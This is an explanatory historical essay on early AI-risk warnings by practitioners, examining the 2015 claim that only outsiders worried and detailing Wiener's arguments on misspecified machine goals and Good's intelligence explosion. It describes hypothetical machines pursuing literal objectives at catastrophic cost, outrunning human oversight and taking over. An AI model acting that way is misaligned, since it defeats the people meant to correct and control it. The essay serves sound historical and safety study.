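# AI researchers who warned of advanced AI risk before 2017, and why their warnings were overlooked

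## The claim that only outsiders were worried, and what would refute it

In 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates each said publicly that artificial intelligence might one day grow beyond human control. Journalists and AI researchers soon commonly replied that none of these men worked on AI, and that the people who did were not worried. This outsider claim is about who was worried, so it could be false even if the worry was mistaken. Several people who built, studied or taught AI had given similar warnings, some of them half a century before Hawking did.

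A few terms recur in the dispute. Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. A superintelligence far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which excludes a war that kills millions but from which people recover. A practitioner is someone who builds AI systems, researches them or teaches the subject, though people disagreed in 2015 about who qualified.

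### The warnings and the reply

Musk had already likened AI to nuclear weapons on Twitter when an audience member asked him about AI at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 October 2014. He guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). He compared AI research to summoning a demon, as in stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control it. He also wanted international regulation (Kedmey, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, 2014).

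Hawking, who had co-written a newspaper article in May that year about the danger, gave another warning on 2 December. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was responding to a question about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution would hold people back.

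Gates, a founder of Microsoft, gave his view in a Reddit question-and-answer session in late January 2015. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, and to become a concern a few decades later. He did not understand why some people were unconcerned. The BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* reported this alongside the opinion of Eric Horvitz, a researcher who ran Microsoft's main research lab and had said he fundamentally did not expect people to lose control of such machines.

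People were already making this reply by then. On 11 November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, complained of warnings from prominent people "who are in tech but not AI", and attributed their fear to misunderstandings of the progress under way. Erik Sofge gave the reply its best-known wording days after Gates's session, in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Sofge had interviewed the two founders of the AI company Vicarious and two leading figures in deep learning, the method behind most recent advances: Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. "Genuine A.I. researchers", Sofge concluded, were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". In February, Splinter's *The case against killer robots* featured an interview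 with Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. The interviewer described Musk and Hawking as people not intimately familiar with current technology, and Ng as someone who built AI for a living.

In May the technologist Ramez Naam took up the theme in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* He wrote of Musk, Hawking and Gates, "None of them are AI researchers", and then quoted four people who were, including LeCun. Others applied LeCun's remark, which came from Sofge's interview, more broadly than he did. He was discussing people who ask what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards, and he said most of them "are not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists".

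Brooks repeated the claim in July 2017, when he told an audience at MIT that those who gave such warnings had in common that "they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*). Within months, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2017) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that talk of a coming AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people without work experience in the field, citing Brooks in a footnote.

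### Three readings

These statements combine at least three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. On the *none* reading, no practitioner was worried. On the *few* reading, some were, but not many. On the *ignorance* reading, knowing how the systems work makes people less worried, so alarm is a sign that someone does not know. Sofge's writing contains all three. His online sentence about genuine researchers sounds like a flat denial that any of them worried. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in the March 2015 issue of Popular Science, he wrote that "few are particularly worried", and a few lines earlier that even Musk and Hawking might lack "a solid understanding" of the research.

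One worried researcher is enough to refute the *none* reading, however many colleagues were unworried. But that person must count as a practitioner by a standard that doesn't depend on their opinions. Sofge explained "genuine" researchers as those who struggle to make systems function at all. That is a fair test, because it concerns the work people do and a worried researcher can pass it. If a critic instead decides that researchers aren't genuine because they worry, the claim becomes true by definition and nothing could refute it.

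To refute the claim, a researcher's worry must also be the one Sofge denied. He denied that researchers feared superintelligence "sneaking up on them", which is a point about suddenness. Someone who expects superintelligence in sixty years, and thinks people will need all sixty to prepare, could agree with him and still regard it as a grave danger. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell objected to critics who treated worrying about superintelligence as the same as expecting it soon. They listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to the risks, and added that to their knowledge none of the four had ever called superintelligence imminent. These men are therefore poor counterexamples to Sofge's sentence, but better ones to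 the broader claim that people in the field saw no danger.

Perhaps nobody would have defended the *none* reading under questioning. "AI researchers are not worried" is a generic sentence, like "dentists don't eat sweets", and a speaker can admit exceptions to it without retracting it. Some of the people who made the claim mentioned exceptions themselves. Ng's interviewer went on to mention Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind as a less optimistic practitioner. Calo acknowledged in a footnote that Russell was "among the handful of AI experts" who worried aloud, and wrote that he had heard established computer scientists voice some version of the fear at several events. But someone who saw only the headline "A.I. Researchers Know Better" would not have learned of these exceptions.

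Testing the *few* reading requires a count, which means deciding in advance who is a practitioner, drawing a sample without regard to opinion, and asking about the danger itself. The writers who made the claim in the press in 2015 had only a handful of quotations. Naam quoted four people. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, assembled five for *Fortune* magazine and chose them because they were reassuring. One was an economist and another an ethicist, so some of the people dismissing the fear were outsiders too. Sofge chose more carefully, picking researchers for their experience in machine learning rather than for views they had already published, but he had only four, and two of them had founded the same company. The blogger Scott Alexander answered Naam with a list of worried researchers in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, but he also chose his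 names by hand. Such lists can show that some researchers worried and others did not, but not what proportion worried.

The wording of the question matters as much as the sample. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, surveyed researchers in 2016 but asked only when superintelligence would arrive, as Russell and Dafoe pointed out. "Not worried" can also describe different opinions. Ng said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw no productive way to work on the problem so early. Bengio rejected the idea that AI might start improving itself and slip out of control, arguing that machine learning is a slow process of extracting information from millions of examples. Yet when Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate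 Us?*, asked him whether it was still important to think now about AI's eventual consequences, he answered "Absolutely" and named military misuse, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. A useful count would need separate questions on how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come and whether anyone can do useful work on it yet, because a researcher can be calm about one of these and uneasy about another.

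Famous counterexamples hardly touch the *few* reading. A dozen worried people in a field of thousands are few, whoever they are.

The *ignorance* reading is the hardest to test, and much of the evidence people gave for it is the wrong kind. LeCun said that most of those who asked a certain question were not AI researchers. Brooks said that the people giving warnings did not work in AI, and Calo said nearly the same. All three were describing who was in the worried group. Testing the *ignorance* reading requires comparing how common worry is among people who know the field with how common it is among people who don't.

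Outsiders can make up most of the people worried about superintelligence even if practitioners are just as likely to worry. Suppose that 100,000 people have an opinion about it, that 1,000 of them are practitioners, and that half of each group is worried. Then 500 practitioners and 49,500 outsiders are worried. Outsiders make up 99 percent of the worried, but also 99 percent of the unworried. Naam, by his own account, was not an AI researcher either. Practitioners are a small part of the public, so almost any opinion about AI will be held mostly by people outside the field.

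A proper test would ask the same question of people at several levels of expertise, say deep learning researchers, computer scientists in other specialties and educated laypeople, and see whether those who know more worry less. Even a clear result would not show why. People who expected AI to end badly may have been less likely to make a career of it. Practitioners also had something to lose from public fear. Bengio told Sofge that alarming talk might turn away investors and students, and that "crazy people" who believed it might attack researchers. He may have been right, and nothing suggests that he was insincere, but a group with such reasons to dislike an idea might reject it for reasons other than what its members know.

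The kind of expertise also matters. Ng knew "the stuff we work on today" well and saw no realistic path from it to software that turned evil, but the warnings were about machines that nobody had yet built. Familiarity with current systems should help a person judge how far they are from human-level AI. It is less clear that it helps in judging what a far more capable machine would do. Experts can also badly misjudge how far off a breakthrough is. Dafoe and Russell recalled that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. One case is weak evidence of how often experts err, and a critic could cite many predicted breakthroughs that never came.

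An expert who sounds the alarm therefore shows that alarm does not require ignorance, but the *ignorance* reading describes a general tendency, which can survive exceptions. Even one exception refutes the *none* reading, and four cases are the strongest evidence against it. Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a textbook that Slate Star Codex says is used at 1,200 universities, began to warn publicly in 2014. That same year, DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, made an AI ethics board a condition of the company's sale to Google. I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Turing at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park and helped build some of the first computers, published in the 1960s his speculations on machines cleverer than any person. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication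 in animals and machines, had set out his warning by 1960.

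## Norbert Wiener: machines that pursue the purpose they are given

Norbert Wiener's interest in thinking machines grew out of his work on anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes several seconds to reach a plane, so a gunner must aim at where the plane will be by then. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on a device to predict that position from the plane's recent path. It relied on a theory of how to forecast a fluctuating quantity from its past, which MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, credits jointly to Wiener and the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. According to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, neither his device nor a competing system from Bell could reliably shoot down planes until proximity fuses, which set off a shell near its target, became available in 1944, and by then the Bell system was good enough.

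Wiener also generalized from this work. According to the historian Galison (1994) in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, he came to see the predictor as a model of the enemy pilot's mind, then of the gunner's, and then of feedback throughout the human body. A system with feedback compares its current state with a target and uses the difference to correct itself, as a thermostat does when it switches on the heating in a cold room. The psychologist Pinker credits Wiener with explaining purposes and goals in these terms. On this account, a machine can have a purpose without wishing for anything, because it needs only a target and a way of getting closer to it.

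People later disagreed about whether cybernetics, the field Wiener built on these ideas, counted as AI. John McCarthy said he coined the term "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid having to argue with Wiener (quoted in Markoff, *Second Thoughts on Autonomy*).

### The argument in Science

On 27 December 1959, Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose journal *Science* printed a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which could make them both effective and dangerous. He disagreed with people who believed that a machine must always remain under its maker's control and who laughed at the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler for predicting that machines might come to rule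 mankind. They based this belief on an opinion Wiener attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it.

His main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts), which Arthur Samuel had written at the computer company IBM. A simple game-playing machine scores every legal move and makes the one with the highest score. The score might combine how many squares the player commands, how freely the pieces can move and how many pieces are left, with weights chosen by the programmer. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, his last book on the subject, Wiener gave 10, 3 and 2 as possible weights, and 9, 4 and 4 as an alternative. If one move rates 5 for command, 2 for mobility and 1 for pieces, and another rates 4, 4 and 2, the machine chooses the first move under the first weights, by 58 to 56, and the second move under the alternative weights, by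 60 to 57.

A machine with fixed weights can be beaten by the same trick every time. One that learns keeps a record of its games, periodically stops to calculate which weights would have best fitted the won games, and then resumes play with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, the checkers program could beat the man who had programmed it.

Beating Samuel was a modest achievement in one respect, since he was by his own admission no checkers expert. Wiener later wrote that Samuel took some instruction and began to win again, although *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported that the program now beat him consistently. But the program's win was enough for Wiener's purpose, because Samuel had written every rule it followed and still could not foresee its play well enough to defeat it. Learning had changed the program's methods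 but not its goal, which was still to win at checkers.

Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task, when it is too late to object. He compared this to a driver who brakes only after the car has hit a wall. People can be too late in this way even if the machine is no cleverer than they are, as long as it acts faster than they can follow.

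Wiener used an example from medicine to explain why an off switch does not remove the difficulty. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he receives no signals about the position of his body. Similarly, people in charge of a very fast machine might be able to stop it at any time but not find out soon enough that they should.

Wiener therefore concluded that if we use a machine that we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Stuart Russell took up this sentence more than half a century later.

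Wiener's argument is conditional, which makes it stronger than a prediction of disaster would have been. A machine does serious harm only if its purpose is badly chosen and people either fail to notice the results or cannot stop it. A critic could therefore answer him by showing that people will always be able to step in, or that they will always manage to say what they want.

### Winning the game and losing the country

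Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch their missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because the number it needed would probably wipe out humanity, and because the weapons would change before it gained enough experience. Its designers would have to train it on war games, as armies already trained their officers, and someone would have to define what counted as winning.

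Suppose the designers award ten points for each enemy missile base destroyed and subtract ten for each of their own bases lost. They don't mention cities, because they all know that cities matter. The machine plays thousands of games and finds a strategy that destroys one extra enemy base but loses every city on its own side. Under the rules, that strategy scores ten points higher. In Wiener's words, the machine might "win a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its own survival.

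The machine in this story does what it was built to do, and a better machine would make matters worse, since it would be more likely to find a strategy that nobody had thought to rule out. The analogy between checkers and war is still something of a stretch, because it is easy to tell who has won at checkers. Wiener knew this, and pointed out that a machine can learn a task only if there is a clear test of success. Without one, he wrote, the task is like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules. But he expected people to want the machine's help with war and business anyway, and to make up a clear test for the purpose, with the danger coming from whatever that test left out.

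His claim about what governments were doing was weaker, because he offered almost no evidence for it. In the book he wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was toying with such machines.

Wiener made the same point with Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". A boy whose master has told him to fetch water remembers part of a spell and uses it to make a broom do the work. The broom works promptly and well, but when the tub overflows, the boy finds that he has forgotten the words to stop it. He is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the words in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found them.

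Wiener also gave an example from business. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and it fills his warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. He goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is the least convincing of the three examples, since most factory owners would notice the unsold bottles. But it shows how ordinary the mistake could be, because maximum productivity is usually a sensible goal for a factory, as long as somebody notices when the orders stop.

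### From an unpublished essay to a last book

Wiener had held the central idea for at least eleven years. In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, asked him what the "ultimate machine age" would probably be like. Wiener wrote an essay, "The Machine Age", and rewrote it when Markel was dissatisfied. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* says that Markel then asked for another copy of the first draft so he could combine the two versions, and that Wiener declined. The newspaper never ran the piece. According to *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013), Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar studying Karl Popper, came across it in the MIT archives in December 2012.

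The essay already contained the genie fables and the moral Wiener drew from them. In a passage that Pessimists Archive quotes, he wrote that machines would do what people asked for, even when people should have asked for something else. By 1960 he could also point to a working program that had surprised its author.

*God and Golem, Inc.* came out in 1964, the year Wiener died. In it he retold W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", which he had already used in *Science*. A couple ask a wish-granting charm for £200, then learn that their son has died in a factory accident and that the company is offering them £200 in sympathy. Wiener expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. A war machine would pursue victory even if this meant exterminating its own side, unless its programmers had included that side's survival in the definition of victory.

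He also explained why people do not suffer from this all the time, even though they are usually careless in saying what they want. People pursuing a goal check at each stage whether they are getting closer to what they had in mind, and they can turn back. A person who asks a builder for a bigger kitchen can object when the builder starts to knock down the bathroom. Wiener feared a machine that did all this checking itself and that nobody could inspect until it had finished. Its designers would have to foresee every difficulty at the start, instead of looking a little way ahead and dealing with new ones as they arose. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree.

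Engineers of the time put some faith in failsafe devices, which ensure that if a machine breaks down, it does so harmlessly. A pump, for instance, can be built to empty itself when it fails instead of exploding. Wiener approved of such devices but thought they protect people only against dangers already recognised. He gave the example of a remote danger of human extermination, which people might not notice until it arrived unless they studied society very carefully.

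Wiener's remedy was to keep people involved in the work. A translating machine could offer several versions of each sentence for an expert linguist to choose from, and a diagnostic machine could pick out signs of illness and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. This is sensible advice for translation and medicine, where there is usually time for a second look, but it helps less with the missile machine, which people would want largely because it could decide faster than they could.

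### Jobs, war and control

Only some of Wiener's warnings about technology were about machines getting out of control. He also expected automation to cause mass unemployment. In the 1949 essay, as quoted by Pessimists Archive, he foresaw factories with practically no employees and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", and in the preface to his 1964 book he wrote that such unemployment was "no longer conjectural". The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki outraged him too. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* notes that he refused to join military and corporate projects he thought would make such threats more likely.

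In these cases the machine does what its owner wants. A manufacturer who installs robots to dismiss his workers has given the robots the purpose he intends, and the workers suffer because his interests differ from theirs. An air force that drops an atomic bomb on a city understands what the bomb is for. The warning about control concerns harm that even the person giving the orders does not want. It covers the missile machine, although that machine is a weapon, because the generals who switched it on would be as horrified by the result as anybody else.

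The outsider claim was about losing control of the machines, so Wiener's views on badly chosen purposes count against it, but his views on factory work do not. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude. The danger, he said, was essentially intellectual laziness.

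Wiener is an imperfect counterexample because he rarely wrote about anything like superintelligence. In 1960 he thought the brain would remain superior at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least", and in 1964 he thought a computer as powerful as the brain would need a large office building. He also did not consider runaway machines the worst problem of the day. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he called overpopulation "by far the most serious danger confronting mankind at the moment".

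### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Samuel had spent years building the program that Wiener used as evidence, and he thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He said that a machine has no will and that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

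Samuel supported this by arguing that a machine's apparent intentions all come from its programmer. The programmer specifies some of them in advance. The machine derives the others, which Samuel called subsidiary intentions, from the first kind by following rules that the programmer also specified. For example, when the checkers program gives up a piece to set a trap, nobody told it to make that particular sacrifice, but the move follows from its instructions to win and to search for winning moves in a certain way. Samuel saw no point in this process where the machine could acquire a will of its own. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

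Burck reported Samuel's second argument in 1964. Samuel expected that machines would one day modify their own rules and design more powerful machines, but people would first have to understand the matter better to show them how. Human control would therefore grow along with the machines' abilities. Samuel acknowledged an apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that could act independently of people, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

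Samuel's argument about the will is probably correct, but Wiener did not need to deny it. The broom in Goethe's poem floods the house without wanting anything. The war machine has no ambitions of its own either, and Samuel's account describes quite well how it would come to sacrifice the cities. That decision is a subsidiary intention in exactly his sense, because it follows from the goal and rules its programmers supplied.

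Wiener had said much the same himself. In "The Future of Automatic Machinery", a paper of the early 1950s, he wrote that the dangers of the machine came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which it would embody, and not from "an independent will". The quotation comes from Samuel's (1981) comments on that paper, which contrasted its good sense with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" and added that its conclusion was still valid. Samuel seems not to have noticed that Wiener's 1960 warning was about a machine that embodies our stupidities and acts on them too fast for anyone to stop it.

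"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean two things. It may mean that everything a machine does results from its instructions and data, which is true but not reassuring, because instructions have consequences that programmers do not expect. Or it may mean that the machine does only what its programmer foresaw, which would be reassuring but is false. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener replied that a programmer who had foreseen everything would easily beat his own program, and Samuel had lost to his. I. J. Good (1962) made a similar point about the saying that computers do only what people program them to do. He wrote that it had been useful for explaining early computers to beginners but had "begun to wear thin" now that programs could play checkers and prove theorems.

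Samuel's reply was stronger against one part of the 1960 article, Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to slaves. Wiener recalled that clever Greek philosophers must often have dominated the Romans who owned them, and he wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone gave him an order, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would acquire any as it became more intelligent. Samuel's reply would have refuted Wiener's case if it had rested entirely on this comparison.

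Samuel's argument about understanding is a stronger objection to Wiener, because it would mean that people never fall as far behind their machines as he feared. But Samuel's own checkers program is evidence against it. The program became better at checkers than he was because he understood how to make a program improve, and he did not need to understand the game better than it did. Samuel also told *Fortune* that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This supports Wiener's point about speed, because a person who wanted to check that analysis before the machine acted on it would be years too late.

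A better reply would have been that people will keep the ability to step in, and Burck suggested something similar. David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that military computers might react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgment. Burck answered that experts were already studying the problem, and that a company that let a machine make its decisions would lose out to smarter competitors. That is reasonable for a bottle factory but less reassuring when the competitors are also in a hurry, since a general who waits to check the machine's advice may lose to one who doesn't.

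Samuel did not change his mind. In 1962 he wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he regretted that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified. By then computers had been spreading through business and government for two decades without any disaster of the sort Wiener described. This is weak evidence against him, because most of those computers kept accounts and records, and clerks usually had time to notice mistakes.

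## I. J. Good: machines that design better machines

Arthur Samuel expected machines to design more powerful machines one day, but only after people understood how to do it well enough to show them. I. J. Good thought people might have to do this only once. After that, machines would design their own successors, and the speed of progress would no longer depend on human understanding.

Good was a strong chess player, and Britain's chess champion, Hugh Alexander, recruited him to Bletchley Park, where he became Turing's chief statistician. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, describes Good as a main user of Colossus, a room-sized electronic codebreaking machine that read 5,000 characters a second from paper tape. Good and Turing talked about intelligent machines and automatic chess players.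 After the war, both joined the University of Manchester, where Max Newman intended to develop a general-purpose computer.

Good later studied artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple units loosely modelled on brain cells and learn by changing the strength of the connections between those units. He lectured on them at IBM's research centre in 1959 and spoke at the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineering conference in January 1963. That research makes him an AI practitioner, although the machines he had helped to build were for breaking codes.

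### The argument of 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of those talks, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any person. Good did not spell out the next step, which is that if people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it, and the improved machine should be able to design a better one still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

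Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so rarely made this point outside science fiction.

Good's warning is in the proviso, but people who quote the passage often leave it out, which makes the passage sound like good news. Slate Star Codex and the New Statesman (2023) both ended the quotation just before the proviso, even though Slate Star Codex was listing Good among worried researchers.

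The proviso also raises a difficulty that Good did not discuss. People would be asking the machine how to control it, and they could trust its advice only if it were already docile, in which case they would need the advice less. It would be most useful to people who had a docile machine and wanted to make sure that its successors were docile too.

The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost.

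He gave no calculation to support this step, which is weak because a machine that costs twice as much might be only slightly cleverer. The definition also compares the machine with any one person, but designing a computer may take thousands of engineers, and a machine that can outdo each of them might not outdo all of them together. Its owners could presumably build more than one, but that would cost more.

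Good warned about ultraintelligent machines, but he also wanted one built soon. His paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He expected the machine to give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and thought it might solve problems created by "microbes and men" as well as those it created itself. He had read an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth 100,000 million pounds or more to the world, and he suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". But he added that the sign was uncertain, so the machine might instead do harm on that scale, and he mentioned the possibility that the human race would become redundant.

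Good forecast that people would more probably than not build such a machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Dafoe and Russell's remark that he never called superintelligence imminent is still fair, since his forecast allowed thirty-five years, but a sceptic in 2015 could reasonably have held the missed date against him. His guesses about the design were more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, which would use language well and learn partly from reward and punishment, though he also thought its artificial neurons might communicate by miniature radio.

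The introduction and the discussion of ultraintelligent machines take up about six of the paper's fifty or so pages, excluding references. Most of the paper is about how brains store meanings and recall memories, because Good thought people would need to understand this before they could build such a machine. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to an assembly of brain cells that are active together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups of cells that several assemblies share and that stay active for a while after an assembly stops firing. On his theory, the meaning of a statement lies largely in the subassemblies it leaves active. He compared remembering a name to searching a library with several index terms at once, and devoted many pages to the probabilities involved.

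He also argued that a brain stores meanings because this saves space. If each idea can be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that stored only wordings would need 10,000 connections to link two ideas, one for each pair of wordings, while a brain that stored meanings would need only one. This argument has nothing to do with keeping a machine docile, and a researcher who read the paper for its theory of memory could easily have missed the warning.

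Good also wrote for non-specialists, arguing in *New Scientist* in 1965 that people could ultimately build a machine to match or even exceed human intelligence (Toon, 2016, *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*). Hawking's May 2014 newspaper article also cited Good's argument.

### How fast the machines improve

Good did not say how long each redesign would take, and the explosion depends on it. In an invented example, the first redesign takes 24 months and produces a machine twice as good at designing machines. If each later redesign is no harder and doubles that ability again, the second takes 12 months, the third takes 6, and so on. The total approaches 48 months but never passes it, however many redesigns there are.

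Now suppose each redesign is also twice as hard as the one before, perhaps because the machines have already made the easy improvements. The designer is twice as good but has twice as much to do, so every redesign takes 24 months and there is no intelligence explosion.

| Redesign | Months needed if difficulty stays the same | Total so far | Months needed if difficulty doubles | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
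| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 24 | 48 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 24 | 72 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 24 | 96 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 24 | 120 |

More generally, if each machine is *a* times as good a designer as the last, and each redesign is *h* times as hard, then each redesign takes *h*/*a* times as long as the one before. When *h* is smaller than *a*, the times shrink and their total is 24/(1 − *h*/*a*) months, which comes to 48 in the example. When *h* is larger than *a*, progress slows. If difficulty triples while ability doubles, the first three redesigns take 24, 36 and 54 months.

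Good's stated premises are true in all of these cases. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, and the machine does it better than people. He also needed to assume that the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them. He gave no evidence for this, so his "unquestionably" was too strong.

People might not be safe even without an explosion. If every redesign takes 24 months and doubles the machine's ability, then after 20 years the machine is about a thousand times as good a designer as at the start. People are still left far behind, but they have more time to notice and respond. An explosion also wouldn't have to go on forever to matter. Five redesigns make the machine 32 times as good, and in the faster case they take less than four years.

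"Twice as good" can also mean either faster or more intelligent. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguished a speed explosion, in which simulated minds run faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion. A machine that had the same thoughts in half the time would finish its next design sooner, but that design might not be any cleverer.

### Floridi's turkeys

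The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi made fun of the idea. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), he traced the fear of evil, ultraintelligent machines back to Good's passage. He had already set out his objections in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), where he borrowed a joke from *The Economist* about turkeys, whose average weight had risen from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30. If this continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Floridi's point was that growth that looks exponential often follows an S-shaped curve, so it eventually slows down and stops.

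This is a good answer to the people he was mainly criticising, who relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Good gave a reason for the growth instead of extrapolating a trend. He argued that each machine would design the next one. Turkeys are different because farmers do the breeding, and being heavier does not make a turkey any better at that job.

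Even so, Floridi is right that the growth must stop somewhere. No machine could complete infinitely many redesigns in 48 months, if only because manufacturing the parts takes time. But an S-shaped curve is reassuring only if it levels off near human ability, and its shape doesn't show how high it will go. Good had some reason to expect a higher limit, because he thought computers would probably be able to send pulses about a million times as fast as the brain. Speed is not the same as intelligence, but it would be surprising if the brain, with such slow parts, were already close to the best possible.

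Floridi also objected to the assumption that anyone would build the first machine. He granted that true AI was logically possible but called it "utterly implausible", because nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it. He agreed that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said they would also be in deep trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

This is a more serious objection to Good, because an intelligence explosion can't start without the first ultraintelligent machine. But it depended on the state of engineering in 2015, and it has become much less convincing as AI has improved. Superintelligence also differed from the Four Horsemen because several well-funded companies were already trying to build it.

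Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (posted as lukeprog, 2012), quotes a 1970 paper in which Good said that even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its consequences would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to consider them. He wanted someone to start an association to do this, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

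### Did Good change his mind?

Barrat had always grouped Good with the optimists. Then Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She later found him a biography that Good had written, playfully and in the third person, for the IEEE Computer Society, which had requested it when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. According to Barrat, nobody read it out at the ceremony, and probably only Pendleton knew it existed.

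Good wrote in the biography that his opening sentence about the survival of man dated from the Cold War, and that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings".

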